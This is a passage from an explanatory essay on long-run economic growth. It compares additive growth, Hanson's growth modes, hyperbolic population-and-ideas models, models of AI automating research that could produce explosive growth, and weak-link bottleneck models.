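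These findings are consistent with Helpman and Trajtenberg's first stage. But a technology that never paid off would produce much the same findings at this point, so weak productivity figures are not evidence for or against the theory until firms have had time to reorganize.

### Waves or steps

Some of the waves in a chart of growth rates may come from plotting growth as a percentage. Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity grows by roughly the same amount each year, rather than by the same percentage. If the US level in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since then. As the level rises, that constant gain becomes a smaller percentage of it, so the growth rate falls from 2.45 percent in 1947 to 1.6 percent in 1970 and 0.9 percent in 2019. The slowdown since the 1970s would then need no special explanation.

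Philippon tested this by fitting a straight line and an exponential curve to the American data up to 1983 and extending both to 2019. The straight line came much closer to the actual data. Across 23 countries between 1890 and 2019, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30 to 60 percent larger than the straight-line model's. Thailand and Taiwan, which grew very fast, also followed straight lines.

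In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, this is the case where r is zero, so the yearly gain does not depend on the level already reached. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. At the post-war American pace, successive doublings take about 41, 82 and 163 years.

Philippon's data do not fit easily with the idea of a self-reinforcing wave. If better core technologies and better complements kept speeding each other up, the yearly gains should grow as a wave progresses, but in his data they do not. The feedback may still exist but be cancelled out as new ideas become harder to find. Output per hour does rise by growing amounts, but in his model this happens because people accumulate capital.

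Philippon also argues for additive growth without relying on curve fitting. If the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, exponential growth would imply that output per hour today would be twice as high, which he finds implausible. With additive growth, the economy would be about 15 percent larger.

The record fits a pattern in which productivity rises by a fixed amount each year only if that amount occasionally changes. Philippon finds such changes in Britain around 1650 and 1830 and in the United States around 1933. As a share of productivity at the time of each change, the new yearly gain was 0.35 percent for the 1650 change, 0.82 percent for 1830 and 3.26 percent for 1933. With those fixed gains, productivity would take about 290, 120 and 30 years to double from its level at each change.

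Two of the three breaks support the theory of general-purpose technologies. The one around 1830 matches Crafts's date for when steam began to matter, and the American one follows the electrification of factories. The third, around 1650, came before any steam engine. Philippon's British series is based on income per person, so that break may reflect longer working hours and the spread of cottage industry. The computing surge, which is the best measured, was too small or too short to register as a break.

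Philippon's breaks also look more like steps than waves, since the yearly gain never falls back to its old size. He leaves open whether a technology's effect fades, and suggests that growth might have been slow in the late 1970s because electricity's influence was declining, and might have recovered a decade later because computing's was beginning. With only three breaks, one of them in the middle of the Great Depression, the data cannot show whether such effects fade.

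Breaks in the pace of growth become visible late, which may be the most practical result for anyone watching for an AI wave. Forecasters applying Philippon's method in 1830 would not have recognized the change of pace until about 1850. A larger change would show up sooner, but one the size of the computing surge could end before statisticians agreed that it had happened.

### Are the best complements used up?

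Gordon thinks that nothing comparable to the wave of 1920 to 1970 will happen again, because many of its benefits could come only once. Houses already have running water and electric light, and travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet in about a century but has hardly become faster since. The spread of secondary schooling and the movement of women into paid work were also one-time changes. He argues that computers transformed communication and entertainment, but that these make up a much smaller part of life than food, housing, transport and health. Philippon's results partly support him, because the constant American pace includes the effects of better education and could fall if the country cannot repeat the educational gains of the twentieth century.

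Proponents of this view reply that a wave ends when its complements are exhausted, but that this does not prevent the next wave. In Philippon's model, there is a 0.5 to 1 percent chance each year that a new general-purpose technology will reset the pace of growth. The new pace is proportional to the level of productivity already reached, because such a technology raises the value of much of what people already know how to do. Electric motors, for example, improved looms and lathes that had existed for generations. Gordon's list shows that the complements of electricity and plumbing are largely used up, as the theory would predict, but it doesn't show how many complements a different core technology would have.

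In 2016 Gordon forecast that American output per hour would grow by 1.2 percent a year between 2015 and 2040. Since 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, nearly twice as fast, although that official figure excludes government and farming, and output per hour in the whole economy usually grows a little more slowly. His forecast looks too pessimistic so far, even if AI had little to do with the faster growth.

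Carollo and colleagues judge that AI has the three marks of a general-purpose technology: it is spreading widely, it is prompting related inventions, and the core models keep improving. It also appears to be speeding up research. Electrification was slow partly because human engineers had to invent each complementary technology and redesign each factory. AI systems that did a large share of that work could shorten the first stage of a wave, and if they also improved the core technology, the yearly gains might start to grow with the level reached. Philippon notes that truly exponential growth requires discoveries to feed back into the tools that produced them. He found it hard to think of examples of such feedback outside computer manufacturing, and thought it all but impossible in services without "a true AI revolution".

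## Two readings of very long-run growth: a few distinct modes or one continuing acceleration

The waves of growth from steam, electricity and computers all fall within the past three centuries, and each added less than one doubling of output per hour. Growth rates have changed much more over longer periods. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while a doubling in the Stone Age probably took many thousands of years. Some economists interpret this record as a few long periods of roughly steady growth, each far faster than the last. Others see a single process that kept accelerating because a bigger economy produces more ideas.

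### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the first reading in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC, most of which the economic historian Brad DeLong had derived from population figures. The table gives the results from Hanson's May 2000 revision.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world output |
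|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

In the model, each mode is an exponential curve that begins long before it is large enough to notice. Suppose an old sector of a million units doubles every 900 years, and a new sector of one unit doubles every 6 years. After 60 years the new sector is still only a thousandth the size of the old one, but after 120 years it is about as large, and from then on it largely determines the overall growth rate. A mode therefore ends when something faster outgrows it, not because its possibilities run out.

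Hanson explained the timing of new growth modes by scale, since a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. His later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, describes each new mode as starting once the previous one has reached the necessary scale.

### How one mode gives way to the next

If the two sectors simply added up, every change of mode would be fairly abrupt. Hanson allowed for slower changes by combining an old sector x and a new sector y in this way:

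output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When the power a is 1, the sectors are simply added together. Growth changes pace gradually when a is below 1, because the sectors are complements, and sharply when a is above 1, because they interfere with each other.

Hanson estimated the substitutability between hunting and farming at 2.4, which he thought made sense because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. His estimate for farming and industry was 0.094, which implies that they were strong complements. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology improved farming.

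These powers greatly affect how long a transition lasts. With Hanson's estimates, the growth rate takes about 430 years, starting shortly after 1800, to go from a tenth to nine tenths of the way between the farming pace and the industrial pace. With simple addition it would take about 40 years. The farming transition took longer, about 2,400 years, but that is enough for less than three doublings at the farming pace, while 430 years is enough for 68 at the industrial pace.

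A slow transition explains why the table gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years even though world output was then doubling about every 15 years. But taken literally, it also means that most of the world economy was still growing in the old way in 2000, long after most output had stopped coming from farms. Hanson suggested that the new mode might be the spread of scientific knowledge through networks of specialists, since the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. A more ordinary explanation is that countries industrialized at different times, which would smooth the world total even if each country changed quickly.

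### Similar numbers of doublings, very different numbers of years

Hunting lasted about 2 million years and farming about 6,900, but they produced similar numbers of doublings. If this pattern holds generally, a growth phase lasts some eight or nine doublings, so faster phases end sooner.

Hanson also found that each mode was roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the one before, counting the growth of animal brains before humans as the first. A similar speed-up would shorten a doubling time of 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. At two weeks each, nine doublings would take about four months. The change would take longer to arrive if the new mode complemented industry as strongly as industry complemented farming. In Hanson's simulation of that case, the economy grew by a larger factor within six years of the first noticeable effect than it had in the previous two million years.

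Hanson also gave a much slower case, in which the next mode would double output every two years and last for twenty doublings, more than any mode so far. It would end after forty years, with the economy about a million times larger. He thought growth would very probably run into fundamental physical limits within a few decades of such a change.

Hanson issued a substantially revised version in October 2000. In its abstract, he expects a new doubling time "measured in days, not years", instead of the weeks he gave in the May version, and says that the evidence only weakly suggests this. The conclusion also became more tentative. In May he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century. In the later version, which Holden Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth*, he wrote that it "could see" one, with a doubling time of roughly two weeks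 or less.

To check the method, Hanson refitted his curves using only data up to 1900. The three-mode version gave an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years from the full data. But it placed the industrial takeover in 2060 instead of 2020, and so predicted that output would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. He concluded that such models predict growth rates better than transition dates.

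The agreement between the two fits is weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns a future growth rate that nobody can yet fully check. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11 percent a year, which the world economy has never come close to. The years since 2000 offer a partial check, and they count against the three-mode fit, which implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. It only doubled.

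### A loop between people and ideas

The rival reading starts from the fact that one person can use an idea without depriving anyone else of it. A larger population has more inventors, and each invention can help everybody. Before modern times, better technology mostly led to more food and then more people, rather than higher incomes. The larger population then produced ideas faster.

Michael Kremer turned this loop into a model and tested it in 1993. In its simplest form, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population P, and the number of people the land can feed is proportional to the level of technology. Population then grows at the same rate as technology:

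dP/dt = cP²

This is the hyperbolic case of the growth equation, with an exponent r of 2. The growth rate is proportional to population, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

Kremer estimated the strength of this effect from population figures going back a million years. He found that the growth rate rose with population to a power of 1.03 in one version and 1.22 in another (reported in Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). Both are close to the simple model's prediction of 1. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population data and, evidently as a joke, named Friday, 13 November 2026 as the day population would become infinite. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

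David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world output, which he considered a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) explains the acceleration with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles the first three, output doubles. If it also doubles technology, each of those three becomes twice as productive and output quadruples. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so all four rise from 2 units to 6 and output grows ninefold, to 36.

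Roodman also added chance to the model, so that plagues and lucky inventions could delay or hasten growth for centuries. He fitted it to output since 10,000 BC and found that the growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.55, which makes r 1.55. The real path mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. Half of the paths simulated from 2019 onward reach infinite output by 2047.

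Roodman takes the result to mean that the system is unstable and that growth could speed up enormously or collapse, but he doesn't expect infinite output. In one simulation, he let economic activity use up natural resources, and explosive growth turned into a crash.

On this reading, a phase has no typical number of doublings. With Roodman's exponent, each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. The doubling from 2000 to 2019 took 19 years, so if later ones followed this rule, the next three would take 13, 9, and 6 years. All doublings after 2019, however many there were, would fit into about 41 years. The phase ends because of factors the equation leaves out.

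### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The loop depends on extra output leading to extra people. Around the late nineteenth century, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they became better off. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth (defined as growth of world output above 30 percent a year) argues that this demographic transition cut the link from output to labour. Capital and technology could still build on each other, but that feedback alone was too weak to keep growth accelerating.

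One explanation for the change, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology raised the demand for skilled workers, so parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each of them. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. World population growth began to slow later, because the populations of poorer countries were still growing quickly. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s.

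The numbers in Roodman's technical paper allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. In his illustrative economy, a 1 percent increase in any one of capital, skills or the number of workers raises output by 0.3 percent. He puts β, the strength of diminishing returns to research, at about 4, using American research data collected by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, a lasting 1 percent rise in research spending supports a level of technology only a quarter of a percent higher.

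If output rises by 1 percent and all four inputs respond, the effects on output add up to 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.25, or 1.15 percent. This is more than the original 1 percent, so growth accelerates. Without the response of population, the total is 0.85 percent, and each round of feedback is weaker than the last. With these numbers, an economy would accelerate only as long as extra output led to extra people.

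The conclusion depends heavily on β. If β is 1.5, as in Roodman's own illustration, the total without population would still be about 1.27, so falling birth rates could not have ended the acceleration. Roodman's fit to the whole of history also shows little sign that ideas became harder to find over the very long run. The demographic explanation therefore works only if returns to modern research diminish strongly, but not so strongly that the loop would have been too weak even with a growing population.

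The same arithmetic explains why they expect AI to matter. Parents decide how many children to have, but a company can buy more machines to do workers' jobs as its income grows. AI labour would restore the missing 0.3, and machines with built-in skills might make both terms respond more quickly. Karnofsky notes that most growth models predict explosive growth if AI takes over both research and the production of goods. If people still had to do some essential tasks, the number of people could still limit output. Models of how AI research might speed up further AI research add a faster feedback loop to this one.

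### Are the ancient data good enough?

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early figures are too unreliable to show a long acceleration. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He found that archaeological evidence, such as the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, mostly did not show steady acceleration either. He concluded that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration did.

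The evidence for acceleration before the modern era depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1, as a calculation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disagreed with Garfinkel about much else, shows. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. The usual estimates for that earlier period, from some 4 million people to about 200 million, imply growth of only about 50-fold, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, that rate would have multiplied the earlier population about 100 times, close enough to 50 that the acceleration largely disappears. A database that Roodman uses puts the uncertainty for AD 1 at plus or minus 75 percent.

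Early output figures are weaker still, because they rest on assumptions about income. Roodman assumed people lived on $400 a year in 10,000 BC, and filled gaps before 1500 by assuming income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

Roodman tested his result by lowering all the old figures, and then by raising them, changing the oldest figures most. The median date of the explosion moved only to 2050 or 2043. This is reassuring about errors that all go in the same direction, but it provides little evidence about the effect of an error in one crucial figure alone, such as the population in AD 1.

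In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, a power of 1. Growth accelerates to infinity with any power above zero, so rejecting 1 doesn't reject acceleration. In a reply to Christiano in the same discussion, Garfinkel reported that he could not reject zero either, using population data up to 1700. His range for the power ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That excludes Kremer's estimates, but it includes both zero, which means ordinary exponential growth, and many smaller positive values with which growth would still accelerate to infinity, so the regression doesn't settle whether growth was accelerating.

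Roodman also objected that a claim about which curve fits better means little without a model of the errors. Without one, anyone can draw an S-curve through the population figures and call the gaps between curve and data noise. If the curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps rising, the gaps after 1950 will all have the same sign, which random noise would rarely produce. Checking for runs of same-sign gaps can therefore show that a model has the wrong shape.

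His own model does poorly on this check, as he reported. When he predicted each figure by fitting the model only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and every figure since 1990 was low. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than a smooth acceleration would produce, and recent growth has been slower. The fitted curve, which reaches infinity in 2047, was rising by more than 6 percent a year by 2019 and should be rising by about 8.5 percent a year by 2026. Actual growth averaged 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

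This pattern favours distinct modes, and Roodman said he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. Christiano replied that random ups and downs in a continuous process can look like separate modes to someone who draws the boundaries afterwards. He added that growth since 1500, the period with the best data, sped up gradually and fits a sequence of steady exponentials badly. Garfinkel did not think the evidence from those centuries could distinguish the two readings, because a transition lasting a few hundred years would also look gradual and because the arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes had boosted population in Europe and Asia.

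### Generalizing from two completed modes

Another weakness of Hanson's account is that only two modes, hunting and farming, have ended, which better ancient data would not change. Even if their 8.9 and 7.6 doublings were exact measurements and a random sample from a bell curve, a standard 95 percent range for the next mode would run from zero to about 22 doublings. Hanson sometimes added a third case, the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times in 550 million years, but that is a measure of brain size rather than economic output.

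The industrial mode has already lasted for more doublings than either earlier mode. On the simplest version of Hanson's rule, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. When he counted only the doublings after a mode becomes dominant, the predicted date moved to 2067 or 2075.

Even the number of modes depends on the formula. Hanson's other model, which adds four exponential curves together, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent compared with 1.7. It splits the industrial era into one mode in which output doubled every 58 years and another in which it doubles every 15. The jumps in growth rate between modes are less regular in this model, and the forecast for the next doubling time ranges from under three weeks to four years. If the next mode lasted nine doublings, it could take anywhere from six months to 36 years. Both models fit better than a simple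 hyperbola, which had an average error of 10 percent, but they have eight adjustable parameters compared with the hyperbola's three.

The choice between the two readings may matter less for the distant future than for the next few decades. Roodman points out that a series of ever faster modes also leads to something like a singularity. If a mode that doubled output every two weeks were followed by one 150 times faster, the new mode would double output every two or three hours and last about a day. Hanson, however, was unwilling to assume that the series would be endless.

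If acceleration is continuous, the growth rate of the whole economy should rise as output does. If Hanson is right that growth comes in distinct modes, total output may give little warning before a new mode takes over, and forecasters would instead look for a small part of the economy that has long been growing much faster than the rest. In 2000 he mentioned computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades, but he cautioned that nearly all such processes slow down once the size of the whole economy begins to limit them.

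## The view that linked advances in AI, chips and output keep accelerating growth

Computer hardware has improved quickly for decades without making the whole economy accelerate. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out what would have to change for growth to become explosive. In their model, several fields of research form a network in which progress in one field makes research in the others more productive. Each field would slow down on its own as ideas become harder to find, but the links can be strong enough to make up for this. They define explosive growth as growth faster than any exponential, rather than growth above 30 percent a year.

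### Two technologies that help each other

The simplest network has two technologies, software (S) and hardware (H):

growth rate of S = k × H^φ₁ / S^β₁

growth rate of H = k × S^φ₂ / H^β₂

As before, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The new symbol, φ (phi), is the spillover, or how much one technology helps research on the other. If φ₁ is 0.6, chips that are 1 percent better raise the growth rate of software by 0.6 percent. Growth explodes if the product of the spillovers is larger than the product of the diminishing returns:

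φ₁ × φ₂ > β₁ × β₂

If chips become 1 percent better, software research speeds up, and software can improve by an extra φ₁/β₁ percent before diminishing returns cancel the speedup. Each extra percent of software improvement then supports an extra φ₂/β₂ percent of hardware improvement. If the two fractions multiply to more than 1, the resulting improvement in chips is larger than the initial 1 percent, and the next round is larger still.

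In an invented example, both technologies start at a level of 1, grow by 10 percent a year at first, and have a β of 0.5, so the product of the βs is 0.25. If both spillovers are 0.6, their product is 0.36, which is above 0.25. Both technologies then improve 1,000-fold in 50 years and another 1,000-fold in the next 25. If both spillovers are 0.4, their product is 0.16, which is below 0.25, and the first 1,000-fold improvement takes about 100 years and the second about 200. Without spillovers the first would take about 600 years, so even spillovers that are too weak to cause explosive growth can make growth much faster.

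Because the spillovers are multiplied together, a strong one in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other, but if either is zero, there is no loop. Better chips already help software research a great deal. How much software helps chip research depends on how much of that research AI can do.

### Adding the rest of the economy

The full model adds an economic loop. AI labour, the amount of work AI can do, depends on the quality of the software and the quality and number of chips. Higher output pays for more chips, other machines and research, which raise output further. Machines play the role that extra people played in the older loop, which ended when birth rates fell.

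Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in some activity, and a 1 percent increase in AI labour raises the total effort in that activity by f percent. All the loops now run through AI labour, so their strengths add up, and growth explodes if

f₁/β₁ + f₂/β₂ + f₃/((1 − α)β₃) + f₄ > 1

The number 1 stands for software research, 2 for hardware research, 3 for research in the wider economy and 4 for ordinary production. The symbol α is capital's share of income, about a third.

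Each term is the percentage by which AI labour eventually grows through one channel after an initial 1 percent increase. Extra software research improves the software, and extra hardware research improves the chips. Research in the wider economy raises output, which pays for more machines, and those machines raise output further. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for these repeated rounds and makes the effect about one and a half times as large. AI used in production also raises output, and so pays for more machines, without any research. When the four effects add up to more than 1 percent, growth accelerates.

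Davidson and colleagues use a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the wider economy. If AI did everything, the four terms would be 1, 5, about 0.48 and 1, which add up to nearly 7.5. If AI does the same share of every activity, the sum passes 1 when that share reaches about 13 percent. If AI works only in software and hardware research, the terms total 6 at full automation, so the threshold is 17 percent. If it works only in hardware research, the threshold is 20 percent.

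These thresholds are low mainly because of the hardware term, which makes up two thirds of the total. Automating all the research in the wider economy and nothing else would not be enough, because it would contribute only 0.48 of the required 1.

### Six years to infinity

In a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Within six years, growth reaches a singularity, the date at which the equations give an infinite result. Automating 5 percent is enough because growth accelerates when the sectors' contributions total more than 1. Full automation of software research contributes exactly 1, which on its own would give steady exponential growth, and the other sectors add about 0.32, most of it from hardware.

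The six years are the time the equations take to reach infinity. A real phase would have to end differently, and we can't use the equations to predict when, because once the sum is above 1 it stays there. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates the problem with an example in which the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings and about 17 months, software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. By the same rule, all later doublings, however many there were, would fit into another month and a half.

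A forecaster has to include a limit that stops such a phase to say how long it lasts. That limit could be a ceiling on how good the technology can get, or an input that the loop needs but cannot produce, such as natural resources or data from the physical world.

### Adding a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model software progress alone and add a ceiling on how efficient software can become. Their model starts when AI can do all AI research, and it holds the supply of computing power fixed. The return to research falls as software approaches this ceiling. Their central estimate of the starting return is 1.2 doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

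They estimate about a 60 percent chance that such a phase would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, counting both better software and more computing power. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, has been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is about ten doublings of effective compute, and ten years is about 33. Output would probably grow far less.

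A simplified calculation shows how a ceiling on software improvement affects the growth phase. Suppose software can still improve by a factor of a trillion, or about 40 doublings, roughly the headroom Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate. The return to research starts at 1.2 and falls by the same amount with each doubling, reaching zero at the ceiling. Software used to double once a year, and AI researchers start out eight times as fast. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by about 40 percent.

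In this example, acceleration ends after nine months and seven doublings, when the return to research falls below 1. Software improves by about nine doublings in the first year. Progress falls back to its old pace of one doubling a year after five years, when software has doubled about 23 times. The remaining 17 doublings come more and more slowly.

A higher ceiling lengthens the fast phase more here than under pure hyperbolic growth, where a hundred times more headroom added 36 days. This is because a higher ceiling makes the return to research fall more slowly. With 80 doublings of headroom instead of 40, the fast phase would last about seven and a half years and contain 40 doublings.

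The ceiling is also the least certain of these numbers. The estimate came from asking people how far software might improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong, one of the paper's authors agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

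A software phase could also end before the hardware loops have properly started. Training a new leading model takes about three months, while producing a large stock of better chips takes many months and building a chip factory takes years. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider fairly plausible, software improves about 1,000-fold before progress slows. Later, once AI can also design chips and run the factories, growth picks up again, slowly at first. After the first phase, an observer might reasonably conclude that the acceleration was over.

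### How good is the hardware estimate?

The β of 0.2 for hardware means that chips have become better by about five doublings for each doubling of research effort. Sceptics use the same record to argue against accelerating growth. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, notes that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. That figure is consistent with a β of 0.2, because chips that double in capacity every two years double about 21 times in that period, and an eighteen-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings. Ideas became much harder to find, but slowly compared with how much chips improved.

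The record cannot show whether chip research accounts for all of the industry's progress. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that the figure of five assumes the industry gained nothing from advances elsewhere, for instance in optics or materials. If outside advances contributed to that progress, the return to chip research alone is lower.

The figure also covers all spending on hardware research, including equipment. AI can supply only the thinking, at least until robots can do laboratory work. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate that thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs, which lowers the return from five to three. They then double it to six, because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, and lower it to about four, because returns fall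 over time. They allow for a further reduction because some experts believe current chip technology is approaching its limits, but they still expect a return comfortably above one.

Lower returns to hardware research raise the thresholds considerably:

| What AI automates equally | Return of 5 | Return of 3 | Return of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 20% | 33% | 100% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 25% | 50% |
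| All research and production | 13% | 18% | 29% |

The six-year scenario depends less on hardware than on software, because AI does only 5 percent of the hardware research. Even with a hardware return of one, the sum would be about 1.12. The β of 1 assumed for software is exactly on the line between slowing and accelerating growth. With a hardware return of five, the sum stays above 1 only if software's β is below about 1.5. According to Cunningham and colleagues, past estimates imply that software feedback alone is not enough to accelerate growth.

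In the same research note, which they describe as rough, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent if AI also does chip research, and 90 percent if AI and robots also build the chips. These estimates leave aside regulation and other human obstacles. They also warn that the loops are likely to be strong or weak together, because all three would be weaker if research turns out to depend less on thinking than on something AI cannot supply.

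### Parameters that change

The condition treats β and the share of automated tasks as constants, but both could change a great deal during a phase that lasts dozens of doublings. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect returns to fall eventually, making any period of acceleration one part of an S-shaped curve. The constant values are therefore much more useful for predicting whether acceleration begins than for predicting how far it goes.

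Some changes could work in the other direction. Trammell and Korinek suggest that large AI systems might find combinations of ideas too complicated for a human brain to hold, which would lower β. AI systems doing research might also get in one another's way less than human researchers do. And a laboratory can run many copies of its best system, whereas expanding a human research workforce means hiring less talented people. One study they cite estimates the economy-wide return to research at three fifths after correcting for this fall in talent, compared with the usual estimate of about one third.

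The share of tasks that AI can do is also unlikely to stay fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that are combined in a single measure of software quality. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more of the research that AI can already do, which is like having more researchers, while capability gains increase the number of tasks that AI can do. Even if efficiency gains alone were too weak to keep progress accelerating, capability gains could raise the share of tasks AI can do until the feedback loop was strong enough.

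### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

A more basic objection is that the benchmark model may overstate how easily AI labour can replace human labour. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one, so the tasks that people still do never impose a firm limit. If the elasticity is below one, extra AI labour eventually adds almost nothing, because those tasks limit the pace of research.

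Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. In a hypothetical laboratory with 100 people and 100 equally necessary tasks, the slowest task sets the pace. At first one person works on each task. When machines take over 50 tasks, two people can work on each of the others, and research goes twice as fast. When machines take over 25 more, the pace doubles again. If AI takes over half of the remaining tasks every two years, the pace of research grows exponentially, and if each halving takes less time than the last, it grows faster than exponentially. The machines must also be plentiful enough to keep up, or they become the bottleneck.

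This reply works only while automation continues. If one of the 100 tasks always needs people, all 100 people end up working on it, and the laboratory can never work more than 100 times as fast as it did at first, which is fewer than seven doublings. The disagreement with the weak-link models is therefore largely about the last few tasks, and past automation of easier tasks provides little evidence about them.

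### The range of possible outcomes

Explosive growth is one of several results in Trammell and Korinek's review, which puts many economists' models into a common framework. The outcome depends mainly on whether AI automates production, research or both.

| What AI automates | Circumstances | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | No limit from natural resources | Growth rate itself rises exponentially |
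| Production | Natural resources earn a fixed share of income | Faster but steady |
| Research | Feedback weaker than diminishing returns | Faster but steady |
| Research | Feedback stronger than diminishing returns | Hyperbolic |
| Research | Experiments have to run one after another | Faster but steady |
| Research | Rivals overtake inventions before they pay off | May rise or fall |
| Both | Most cases | Hyperbolic |

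Automating research alone may change little in the long run. With a return to research of one third, it raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. But there could be a burst of faster growth first. By Trammell and Korinek's estimate, if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world has human researchers. The capacity of those chips has been doubling every ten months. If research effort rose 100-fold in this way, it would support about two extra doublings of technology.

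Automating production has a more reliable effect, because machines can then build more machines without more workers. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and capital earns a third of income, as it does now, output per person grows by 1.5 percent a year and doubles in 46 years. At the same rate of technological improvement, if machines do all the work and natural resources earn a fixed 5 percent of income, output grows by 20 percent a year and doubles every three and a half years. This growth is very fast but steady, so a forecaster who looked only for accelerating growth could miss it.

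If AI automates both, scarce resources can eventually end the acceleration. As machines become abundant, a resource they cannot replace earns a growing share of income, and each round of investment adds less to output. In a version of the model with one technology for the whole economy, acceleration stops when that share, multiplied by β, reaches 1. With a β of 3.1, this happens when the owners of land, minerals and energy sources receive about a third of all income. Their share is now below 5 percent and is not clearly rising.

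## The view that the slowest necessary part stops the acceleration early

The linked-technology model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one. Weak-link models set it below one, so the slowest task increasingly limits overall growth as the others improve. Economists often illustrate this with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle.

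Speeding up a task raises output less as the task takes less of the total time. In the mine where draining and cutting each took an hour per ton, a pump ten times as fast reduces draining to 9 percent of the total time. Doubling the pump's speed after that raises output by less than 5 percent, so almost all further progress has to come from faster cutting.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built this into a model of a whole economy. They started from the economist William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of output while slower ones, including many services, grow. In the model, machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. Automating another task raises the share of spending that goes to machines, but the falling price of what machines already make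 lowers it. In one simulation, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The share of tasks left to people approaches zero, but people still earn about two thirds of all income because their work remains essential and expensive. Growth settles at 2 percent a year.

The American record fits this view fairly closely. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth in the United States has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, although a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s. More transistors have not removed the need for people to decide what to compute. Growth was faster in some of the decades Gordon describes than in others, but none of them began a lasting acceleration.

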